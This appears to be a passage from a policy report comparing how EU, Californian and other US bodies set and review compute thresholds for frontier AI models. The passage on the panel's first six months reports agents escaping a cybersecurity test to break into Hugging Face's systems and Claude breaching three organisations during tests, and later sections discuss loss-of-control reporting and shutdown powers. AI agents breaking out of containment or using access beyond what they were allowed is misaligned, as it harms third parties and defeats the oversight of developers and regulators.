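The panel's rules of procedure are a poor place to fix the problem because they govern the panel's conduct, not the AI Office's. The office could perhaps promise explanations when the secretariat agrees to the rules, but it could easily withdraw that promise. The EU treaties require the institutions to give reasons for their legal acts, but closing an alert may not count as a legal act because it doesn't change the company's rights and duties.

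A better solution would be to add a sentence to the Implementing Regulation that requires reasons for closing an alert, modelled on the one for information requests. The Commission could do this with the approval of the member states' committee, without reopening the AI Act.

### How much legal force the panel has

The Commission, not the panel, decides whether to designate a model, change the compute threshold or compel a company to answer the panel's questions. Article 51 does not require the Commission to consult the panel before changing the threshold.

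On the six-step scale of legal force, the panel's position depends on what it is doing:

| What the panel does | Votes needed | What the AI Office or Commission must do | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an opinion on the compute threshold | Left to the rules of procedure | Publish it, with exceptions for secrets | Step 1 |
| Sends a qualified alert | 31 of 60 | Act or close it within two weeks | Slightly above step 1 |
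| Requests company information | 20 of 60 | Decide within two weeks and explain a refusal to the panel | Just below step 3 |

An alert has more force than requested advice because the AI Office has to consider it even if it never asked for it. An alert does not reach step 2 because the Commission can designate a model without hearing from the panel. An information request comes close to a follow-or-explain duty, but the AI Office gives its reasons to the panel rather than the public.

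The panel therefore has more influence over what information it can get than over what happens afterwards, and it has the least formal power over the threshold itself.

### The panel's first six months

The Commission opened applications for the panel in June 2025 and announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then the duties for systemic-risk models had applied for ten months. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, who had supported revising the 10^25 threshold.

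Within two months there was a serious incident to examine. In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. More than 700 agents took part, according to *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a report in the Portuguese business publication ECO.

Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A testing partner's configuration error had given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

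The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face incident with "silence", Soares reports. The AI Office could do little at the time because the Commission's power to investigate began only on 2 August. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor models after release.

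The panel held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They discussed the incidents, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. Afterwards, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to the European Commission. The AI Office asked the companies to report every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether any had affected the EU and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security.

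Accounts differ on when the Commission contacted Anthropic and OpenAI. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office had sent specific questions on 6 November about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites sources who say the Commission approached both companies in October. Both accounts could be right, because KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, with replies arriving on 24 November.

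According to the Commission, the panel added questions about the incidents. This is more plausible than the larger role described by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, which reports that the AI Office followed the experts' advice when it asked about security, outside testing and monitoring. The office had already asked about those subjects in its August requests, six weeks before the special meeting.

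The question about effects on the EU matters legally. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, not models in testing. A Commission official said, in a statement quoted by Punto Informatico, that the Act begins to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. The panel can help establish where a model went and what it did there, but only the courts can settle whether the Commission's reading of the law is correct.

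On 23 November, the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. Members also began to plan work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The Commission did not include the compute threshold among the subjects it announced, although it lists compute measurement among the members' areas of expertise.

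#### Has the panel issued an alert?

There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert. Neither the Commission's report on the November meeting nor its page on the panel mentions one. In early December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies.

This is fairly good evidence but not proof. The secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations, and it is unclear whether an alert counts as either. The AI Office could also have received an alert and closed it without telling anyone outside the panel.

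OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed the incidents, so the AI Office would have learned little from an alert. The lack of one therefore does not show that the panel failed to react. Alerts are more useful for models that officials have overlooked.

Officials may well be overlooking some incidents. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but that it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Panel members who test models or follow the research closely could notice problems that no company has reported. If three members ask, the chair can also have the secretariat organise a public hearing to gather evidence.

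### Is advice enough?

The events of autumn 2026 offer some support for an advisory panel. If Virkkunen's date is right, the AI Office sent questions about the incidents four weeks after the special meeting. The panel added its own questions to a request the office was already preparing, which gave them legal force, backed by possible fines. It did not need to collect 20 signatures or prove that each question was necessary. Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027.

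The AI Office also has practical reasons to listen to the panel. To act against a company like OpenAI, it needs to ask precise technical questions and recognise evasive answers, and independent experts can help with both. If the office already wants that help, giving the panel power to bind it might add procedural disputes without making the panel more influential.

But the panel had this influence because the Commission wanted its help. Virkkunen called the special meeting, and the AI Office decided what to send. The office had already begun asking companies about safety in August, so the panel was urging a course the Commission had already chosen. Because the Commission has not published the panel's questions separately from its own, it is impossible to tell how much the experts changed.

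A disagreement would be a much better test. Suppose 31 members approve an alert about an American company's model while the EU is negotiating a trade deal with the United States. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and the Commission might want to avoid another dispute. It could close the alert within two weeks and give no reason. The members could protest publicly, but their duty of confidentiality might prevent them from explaining what they had found.

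On the record so far, the Commission uses the panel's advice when it already intends to act. There is no record yet of how it responds when the experts want something it would rather avoid. The panel could test this under its existing powers by writing an opinion on whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. France and Germany want a higher figure, while Anthropic now recommends 10^25, so any clear answer would displease someone. The Commission could ignore the opinion, but it would normally have to publish it first.

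## How California and other US governments set the compute threshold

California nearly gave an expert board more power over its compute threshold than the EU's scientific panel has. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024) would have let the state change the threshold only with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law with no board. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes every year, and the Legislature decides whether to make them.

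### The board in SB 1047

SB 1047 would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. The threshold for fine-tuned versions of those models was 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and comparable harms.

The state's Government Operations Agency had to update both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models already found likely to cause such harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies. The new thresholds could not take effect until the board approved them. The board also had to approve the agency's rules on audits and its guidance on preventing harm.

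| Seats | Background | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| 1 | Cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
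| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 2 | Not specified | Senate Rules Committee |

The board could veto the agency's regulations (step 5 on the scale of legal force) but could not lower the threshold itself. If the board rejected the agency's first regulation because it wanted 10^25, the threshold would stay at 10^26, since the bill kept the original figure until the agency adopted a new one.

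The board was also less independent than it looked. Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, which would have kept shareholders of the largest developers out of the industry seat. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member at any time. The bill set no voting rule, and under an ordinary majority vote the governor's five appointees would have been enough to approve a regulation. Since the governor also chooses the head of the Government Operations Agency, the governor could have controlled both the proposal of regulations and the board's power to reject them.

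Neither the agency nor the board could change the $100 million minimum cost, which would have limited how far they could lower the threshold in practice. If a chip performs 10^15 operations per second, reaches 40% of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a model trained at that price with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would still have fallen outside the law. At $1 an hour, the cost rule would have exempted models up to about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so cheaper chips would have raised the effective threshold without any decision by the experts.

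### Why California dropped the board

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto concerned how the bill chose which models to regulate and had little to do with the board. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether a threshold should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He worried that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether companies used a system in high-risk settings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

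He wanted rules that were based on evidence about where the technology was heading and that could keep pace with it. Bennett (2025) quotes him on both points in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*. A board that reviewed the threshold every year would have helped the rules keep pace.

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group to advise on a replacement. Its three leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, and the group took comments from more than 60 experts, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The working group produced the 2025 report by Bommasani and colleagues.

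The report recommended using company disclosures, independent assessments and an incident reporting system to learn more about the risks before imposing detailed rules. This explains why SB 53 relies on transparency, but not why the Legislature kept control of the threshold. According to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report For AI Governance*, the report distinguished four kinds of threshold, based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's performance or its impact, and favoured thresholds that can adapt as the technology changes.

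LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on the draft by outside lawyers, also warned that compute thresholds could become obsolete as algorithms improve and as developers use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

In July 2025, according to Bennett, SB 53 still let the state's Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year. The Attorney General could extend the law only to well-resourced companies at the frontier of AI. If smaller or less advanced developers also turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. This was a sensible compromise, because officials could update an outdated threshold but could not extend the law to start-ups on their own.

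By September, SB 53 no longer included the power. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists its removal among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns". Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three others, including the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. Political bargaining therefore explains the removal better than the experts' recommendations do.

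Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 gives officials no power to set the compute threshold. This is strange, because a badly set threshold would have done less damage under SB 53. The law imposes much lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, and the amendments that removed the officials' power also cut its maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

#### The amendment that left smaller models out

Another September amendment may have mattered more than the choice of who sets the threshold. In the July draft, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 FLOP counted as a large developer. It had to publish a transparency report for every new foundation model it released, including those below the threshold. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and has many possible uses.) The company's safety protocol could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk, but the company had to describe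 how it excluded them. The September version no longer covered foundation models below the threshold.

McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold, which suggests that at least one exceeded it. If so, the July wording would have covered all of Anthropic's 2026 models with the same threshold. A committee reviewing a compute threshold should therefore ask whether it applies to each model or to everything a large developer releases.

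### What SB 53 does instead

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, which oversees the state government's IT projects, to review the threshold. SB 1047 had required its board to be independent of this department. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the department must report to the Legislature on whether and how to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". A large frontier developer is currently defined as a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

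The department does not have to appoint an expert committee. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, it must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, with a preference for matching a federal definition if that fits the law's purposes;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and public bodies;
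- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them;
- how simple the definition is to apply;
- whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Training compute does well on the third and fourth points, which helps explain its appeal to lawmakers, but badly on the fifth, because outsiders often have to estimate it. Capability tests have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Outsiders can repeat a test once a model is public, but a developer cannot test a model before training it.

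The list does not include how much harm models at a given level of compute can do. SB 1047's agency would have had to ensure that its threshold covered models posing a significant risk of critical harm, while SB 53's definition only has to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department's task is therefore narrower and more technical, because it can compare the capabilities of new models without deciding how much danger the public should accept.

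The first report is due within four weeks of McCandlish's disclosure on 4 December 2026. If models that advance the frontier now often take less than 10^26 FLOP, the 10^26 threshold no longer does what SB 53 requires, and the department has a strong case for recommending a lower one. It could also recommend returning to the July approach and covering all of a large developer's models.

But the department will have to make its case with poor data. The transparency reports that developers publish under SB 53 must state a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to state its training compute. The department can ask companies for figures as part of its consultation, but its mandate doesn't require them to answer.

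| Design | Who sets the threshold | Who else has a formal role | How a new threshold becomes law |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Board of Frontier Models can veto | Regulation, once the board approves |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Attorney General | Stakeholders give their views | Regulation |
| SB 53 as enacted | Legislature | Department of Technology recommends | New legislation |

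The Legislature can amend the threshold without waiting for the department and does not have to respond to its report. The department's advice is slightly above step 1 on the scale because it arrives every year, whether or not legislators ask for it.

SB 1047 probably would not have produced a new threshold much sooner, since its first update was also due by 1 January 2027. But a lower threshold could have taken effect by regulation once the agency and the board agreed, whereas under SB 53 a legislator has to introduce a bill. The companies that opposed the Attorney General's power can oppose that bill too.

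There is still a reasonable case for the current design. A threshold decides which companies the state can fine, and voters can hold legislators responsible for that choice more easily than they can a board. Legislators can also change a threshold and the duties attached to it at the same time, which an agency usually can't. However, legislators don't have to explain a failure to act. Requiring them to answer each report within a fixed time would make neglect more visible while keeping the decision with the Legislature.

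### The November 2026 recommendations

On 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident but before the department's first report, Governor Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency to convene national experts and recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws within two months, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The agency also had to consult the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

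The group had four members:

- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive and the first White House chief digital officer;
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and the design of legal systems;
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting director of the White House science office;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who has advised the US AI Safety Institute.

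It is not entirely clear how much of the report is the experts' work. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the recommendations as the panel's, but the Governor of California's announcement presents the agency as the author and the experts as people it consulted. If the agency wrote the report, it could have left out advice it disliked, so the experts may not have agreed with every proposal.

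The report, published on 18 November, recommends state safety standards, independent testing, and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. They would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This new kind of compute reporting would cover how a company uses its chips rather than the size of one training run.

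Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' summary gives a figure to replace 10^26. The announcement calls for baseline standards for "all AI companies", which might make the threshold less important. But independent testing at every stage of training would be very expensive for a company with three employees, so lawmakers will need a threshold for the costlier duties if they want to spare such companies. The shutdown proposal already requires them to define a "large" system.

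#### Incidents outside the law

The governor's order also asked for a wider definition of the safety incidents that companies must report. SB 53 covers only a narrow set, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that. The successive versions of California's rules treat a model that escapes its developer's control quite differently:

| Version | Loss-of-control incidents that developers must report | Usual deadline |
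|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The model acts without a user's request and demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Loss of control causes death, injury or damage to money or property | 15 days |
| SB 53 as enacted | Loss of control causes death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| November 2026 recommendations | More kinds of incident than SB 53 | 48 hours |

Under the enacted version, a model could break into another company's systems and steal its data without its developer having to report a loss of control. Two other categories might apply, but one requires catastrophic harm, and the other requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident would therefore probably have gone unreported even with a threshold of 10^25.

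Bommasani and colleagues had given a good reason for a broader definition. Incident reports can reveal dangers that regulators have not thought to define, and regulators in other industries collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. By limiting reports mostly to cases of actual harm, the Legislature gave up much of that benefit and deprived the Department of Technology of evidence about which models are dangerous.

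#### Legal effect

The recommendations are advice the governor asked for, at step 1 on the scale, and have no legal force. Most need new legislation, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the shutdown power, but the statement CalMatters quotes does not mention the compute threshold.

The order at least produced advice quickly. In two months, four experts and two agencies covered a much wider range of subjects than the department's yearly report will. But the governor asked for the advice only after a series of alarming incidents, while the yearly review takes place even when AI is not in the news. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the ideas under consideration, including the "kill switch" and outside auditors, were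 in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

### Independent verification organisations

California is also trying another way to use outside experts. SB 813, which Newsom signed in 2026, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom's September order sped up both.

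A threshold committee recommends one rule for every developer, usually without inside access to any of them, whereas a verification organisation examines a particular company's models and safeguards and can consider evidence that no general threshold captures. The September order even raised the question of whether each frontier company should have a verification organisation permanently on site. Verification might have caught a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, provided the law required the developer to submit it. A threshold would still be needed to decide which developers need verification.

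The main danger is that companies will choose lenient auditors. A developer that wants its model to stay below an evaluation threshold has a reason to prefer an auditor that allows one attempt at each task over one that allows five. To prevent this, the state would have to specify the number of attempts and other details of the test, and it would need its own technical advisers to do so.

Rif Saurous, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Bommasani and colleagues had already drawn a distinction between contractors hired by a developer and outsiders with no commercial ties to it.

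The November report recommends licensing verification organisations and revoking the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. Assigning auditors would do more to protect their independence, because an auditor that the company did not choose has less reason to please it. Revoking a licence comes after the auditor has already approved some models.

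### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 also set a threshold of 10^26 in the statute itself, so changing it ordinarily takes an act of the legislature. An earlier, broader version of the RAISE Act also covered models that cost about $100 million to train, and some smaller models that cost at least $5 million, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, her office announced a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The unit could develop the expertise to advise on the threshold, but that role alone would not let it change the number.

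A shared threshold lets companies work out once whether they fall under all three laws. It also gives each legislature a reason to wait for the others before changing it. If California alone lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be a frontier model in California but not in New York or Illinois. Legislators who worry about such differences may keep an outdated shared threshold rather than adopt a better one on their own.

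By contrast, a 2026 federal executive order on voluntary reviews of new models before release lets one official, the director of the National Security Agency, set the training compute threshold for covered models. The director can consider classified evidence about cyberattacks and act without a vote in Congress, which is an advantage if a new algorithm suddenly makes smaller models dangerous.

Companies may find it harder to know what applies to them. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, how the reviews would work and whether they were truly voluntary. SB 53's preference for definitions that developers can apply before training addresses this problem. A poorly chosen threshold does companies little harm while the federal scheme is voluntary. If Congress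 made the reviews compulsory, it would have to decide whether one security official should still define who is covered, and whether the director should have to publish reasons.

Congress may take up the question in 2027. Members have proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which has become law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House in November 2026 and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there. Democrats also won majorities in both chambers, but the states may move faster, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

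A federal threshold would affect California even if Congress let the states keep their own laws. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, if this is consistent with the state law's purposes. The figure chosen by the director of the National Security Agency probably matters less, because it belongs to a voluntary scheme. The department may have to consider it as federal guidance but would not have to recommend the same number.

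## How EU comitology committees bind the Commission

EU comitology committees have been able to block the Commission since the 1960s, whereas the experts Governor Newsom consulted could only recommend changes to California's AI laws. The EU committees consist of government representatives rather than independent scientists. There were 334 of them for draft implementing acts in 2023, according to the European Commission's *Working of committees in 2023* (2024). The AI Act has had one since 2024.

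*Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2011), known as the Comitology Regulation, sets the voting rules. A Commission official chairs each committee and presents the draft, but doesn't vote. Members can suggest amendments, and the chair decides whether to put a changed text to the vote. The law that gives the Commission its power determines which of the Regulation's two procedures applies.

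### The advisory procedure

In the advisory procedure, each member state has one vote, and a simple majority (14 of 27) is enough for an opinion. The Commission must take the "utmost account" of the opinion and of the discussion, but it can adopt its draft even if all 27 states oppose it. The chair must tell the committee how the Commission dealt with members' suggestions. The procedure belongs at step 2 on the scale of legal force because the Commission does not have to explain its decision to the public.

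The committee for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, works this way. It gave 22 opinions in 2024, all positive, according to the European Commission's list of committee votes for that year (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025).

### The examination procedure

The examination procedure gives governments much more power. It normally applies to rules of general scope and to measures on health, safety, the environment, trade or tax. The committee decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

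The committee needs this majority either to approve a draft or to reject it. If neither side reaches it, the result is "no opinion".

| Result | In the committee | In the appeal committee |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: a qualified majority in favour | The Commission must adopt the draft | The Commission must adopt the draft |
| No opinion: no qualified majority either way | The Commission may adopt the draft, with exceptions | The Commission may adopt the draft |
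| Negative: a qualified majority against | The Commission may not adopt the draft | The Commission may not adopt the draft |

The rule on "no opinion" has three main exceptions. The Commission may not adopt the draft at this stage if it concerns tax, financial services, trade safeguards or the health or safety of humans, animals or plants. It also may not adopt the draft if at least 14 states voted against it, or if the law in question forbids adoption without an opinion.

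After a negative opinion or a blocked "no opinion", the Commission can drop the draft or give the committee an amended version within two months. It can also send the original draft within one month to the appeal committee, which also consists of government representatives, often more senior ones. The appeal committee normally meets between two and six weeks after the referral and must give its opinion within two months.

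The appeal committee votes under the same majority rule, but if it also delivers "no opinion", the Commission can go ahead, even on health and safety. The exception therefore gives governments a second vote and time to negotiate, but not a veto. The Regulation's preamble adds only that, in sensitive areas such as food safety, the Commission should as far as possible avoid going against a "predominant position" in the appeal committee.

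The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union gave the appeal committee a veto over one kind of measure. The Commission can't adopt definitive multilateral safeguards, which restrict imports from all countries, unless the committee approves them by qualified majority.

The examination procedure is therefore hard to place on the scale. A negative opinion on appeal is a veto (step 5), but if governments are divided, the Commission is as free as it would be at step 2.

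#### Urgent measures

Some laws also let the Commission adopt an urgent implementing act before consulting the committee. The act applies immediately, normally for up to six months, and the chair must submit it to the committee within 14 days. If the examination procedure applies and the committee's opinion is negative, the Commission must repeal the act. If the committee gives no opinion, the act stays in force.

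A separate rule lets the Commission override a committee to prevent serious disruption of agricultural markets or a risk to the EU's finances. The Commission must then submit the measure to the appeal committee immediately, and must repeal it if that committee gives a negative opinion.

### How abstentions produce "no opinion"

The EU's 2023 renewal of its approval for glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, shows how these rules work in a dispute. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while EU agencies concluded that the evidence did not justify that classification.

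The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) published its latest assessment in July 2023. It found no "critical area of concern", its term for a problem that affects every proposed use and so prevents approval. But it found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 uses it examined. It also lacked some data, including on consumers' exposure through food and risks to water plants.

The Commission proposed a ten-year renewal. The committee gave no opinion on 13 October, and because the measure concerned health, the draft went to the appeal committee. That committee voted on 16 November:

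| Position | Member states | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | About 42% |
| Against | 3: Austria, Croatia, Luxembourg | About 3% |
| Abstained | 7: Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Italy, Malta, Netherlands | About 55% |

The supporters easily had enough states but fell 23 percentage points short of the population threshold. Germany had 18.6% of the EU's population, France 15.2% and Italy 13.2%. The draft would have passed if any two of them had voted in favour, but Germany alone would have brought the total to only about 61%.

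The opponents were even further from a majority. If all seven abstaining states had joined them, they would have had ten states and about 58% of the population. A majority required 15 states and 65%, so the result would still have been "no opinion".

An abstention therefore makes both positive and negative opinions harder to reach, and its effect on a positive opinion is the same as that of a vote against. A government divided at home, as Germany's coalition was over glyphosate, can abstain and leave the decision to the Commission.

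Glyphosate's approval was due to expire on 15 December, and the Commission considered itself legally obliged to decide before then. On 28 November it renewed the approval for ten years. It banned using glyphosate to dry out crops before harvest, and told member states to pay attention to effects on wildlife and the environment.

Governments had more influence in 2017, when the previous approval was running out. The Commission first suggested renewing it for up to 15 years, then ten, and finally proposed five. Germany, which had abstained earlier that November, voted in favour on appeal. The 18 states in favour represented 65.7% of the EU's population, just enough for a majority. A committee can thus change a measure considerably without issuing a negative opinion, if the Commission wants a majority enough to negotiate.

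### Genetically modified crops

A company that wants to sell a genetically modified organism (GMO), such as a modified maize, as food or animal feed needs an EU authorisation. EFSA assesses the risks, the Commission drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. For many years these votes have routinely ended in deadlock, with no qualified majority for or against the draft.

In 2024 the responsible committee voted on ten drafts and gave no opinion on any of them. The appeal committee also gave ten "no opinions", and the Commission adopted ten authorisations. On 26 January 2024, for example, the Commission authorised a maize that combines six genetic modifications, along with 30 combinations of some of them. The responsible committee had failed to reach an opinion on 24 October 2023, and the appeal committee had failed to reach one on 28 November.

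The Commission's decisions in these cases generally follow EFSA's assessment. EFSA's opinion is not binding, but the Commission uses it to write the draft, and a deadlock among governments does not stop the draft. The gap in influence between EFSA's scientists and the committee that can bind the Commission is therefore smaller than their formal roles suggest.

The European Parliament has no vote in either committee. For most laws, it can adopt a resolution telling the Commission that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers under the law. The Commission must then review the draft and say whether it will keep, amend or withdraw it. Parliament adopted eight such resolutions in 2023, all on health and food safety.

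### How often committees oppose the Commission

Disputes like these are rare. In 2023 the committees gave 2,039 opinions, about 98% of them positive. They gave no opinion in 31 cases, or 1.5%. The one negative opinion concerned the labelling of two novel foods, and the Commission withdrew the draft.

By contrast, the appeal committee reached no opinion on any of the 22 drafts it considered in the same year, and the European Commission adopted all of them.

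The 2024 figures are similar. The tables for all departments except tax, trade and the Secretariat-General add up to 1,984 positive opinions, 15 "no opinions" and two negative ones. Ten of the 15 "no opinions" came from the GMO committee.

This record could mean that the committees control very little, or that the Commission negotiates until it has a majority. The Regulation requires the chair to seek the widest possible support, and the Commission has little reason to put a draft to the vote if it expects to lose. The statistics don't show how many drafts the Commission changed beforehand or never wrote. Governments can influence a draft before a vote, as they did with the rules for the AI scientific panel, where they used their power over the draft to obtain national quotas.

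Many positive opinions also require no vote. The chair can ask for opinions in writing, and any member who neither objects nor explicitly abstains by the deadline counts as agreeing. In 2024 the committee on human medicines completed 415 written procedures and gave 415 positive opinions. Any member can end a written procedure by asking for a meeting, but this doesn't help a government that overlooked the chair's request.

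A committee's negative opinion may not bind the Commission for long. In April 2024 the committee on air traffic rejected the Commission's performance targets for 2025 to 2029 by qualified majority. The rejection was binding for only five weeks, until the appeal committee gave no opinion on 28 May. Enough governments had changed their votes to end the majority against the targets, though not to create one in favour. The Commission adopted the targets on 12 June.

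### The failed reform of 2017

Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, complained in 2016 that governments forced it to decide on glyphosate because they could not agree among themselves. In February 2017 the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal procedure:

- The appeal committee would ignore abstentions when it calculated the majority, provided that at least 14 states voted for or against.
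- After a "no opinion", the chair could call another meeting at ministerial level.
- The public would learn how each government had voted.
- If there was still no result, the Commission could ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

The ministerial meeting rule in the European Commission's *Amendment of Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2017) leaves the decision to hold such a meeting to the chair, who represents the Commission. Ministers therefore could not have used the rule to delay a draft on their own initiative.

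The rule on abstentions would have mattered most. In the glyphosate vote, 20 states took a position, and the 17 in favour had about 93% of those states' combined population. With abstentions excluded, the appeal committee would have given a positive opinion. The Commission would then have been obliged to renew glyphosate's approval, which it did anyway, and governments would have shared the responsibility.

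A reasonable objection is that the majority would have represented only 42% of the EU's population, because the votes of France, Germany and Italy would no longer have affected the result. Governments sometimes abstain because they find the evidence insufficient, and the proposal would have ignored those doubts. It might also have led them to vote against drafts they would otherwise have tolerated.

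The proposal did not become law. In its report on 2023, the Commission wrote that no progress had been possible that year because Parliament and the Council were still far apart. The 2024 GMO votes took place under the old rules.

Publishing each government's vote would have been a smaller improvement. The committees' public register gives the result of a vote but does not have to show how each state voted. A voter in Italy may therefore not know whether their government supported a pesticide. In June 2023 the EU's General Court annulled a Commission decision to withhold such votes, because the Commission had not shown that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. The Commission appealed the ruling.

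### What the AI Act's committee votes on

Article 98 of the AI Act sets up the committee and applies the examination procedure, but it does not provide for urgent implementing acts. If new evidence showed that the rules for evaluating models were dangerously inadequate, the Commission could give the committee a short deadline, but it could not change the rules before consulting the committee.

The committee met once in 2024 and did not vote. It has since dealt with the rules for the scientific panel and for evaluations of general-purpose models. These are the main measures that matter for such models:

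| Procedure | Measures under the AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Implementing act, with a vote in the Article 98 committee | Rules for the scientific panel; formal approval of a code of practice; common rules if a code is inadequate; procedures for evaluating models and imposing fines |
| Delegated act, without a committee vote | Compute threshold; additional benchmarks; criteria for designating systemic-risk models; methods for measuring the compute that developers document |
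| Individual Commission decision, without a committee vote | Designating a model; requesting information; fining a developer |

Regulation 2026/1744 has since amended the AI Act, so this division may be out of date. The entry on codes of practice especially needs checking against the current text, because the Commission proposed in November 2025 to give up its power to approve a code by implementing act.

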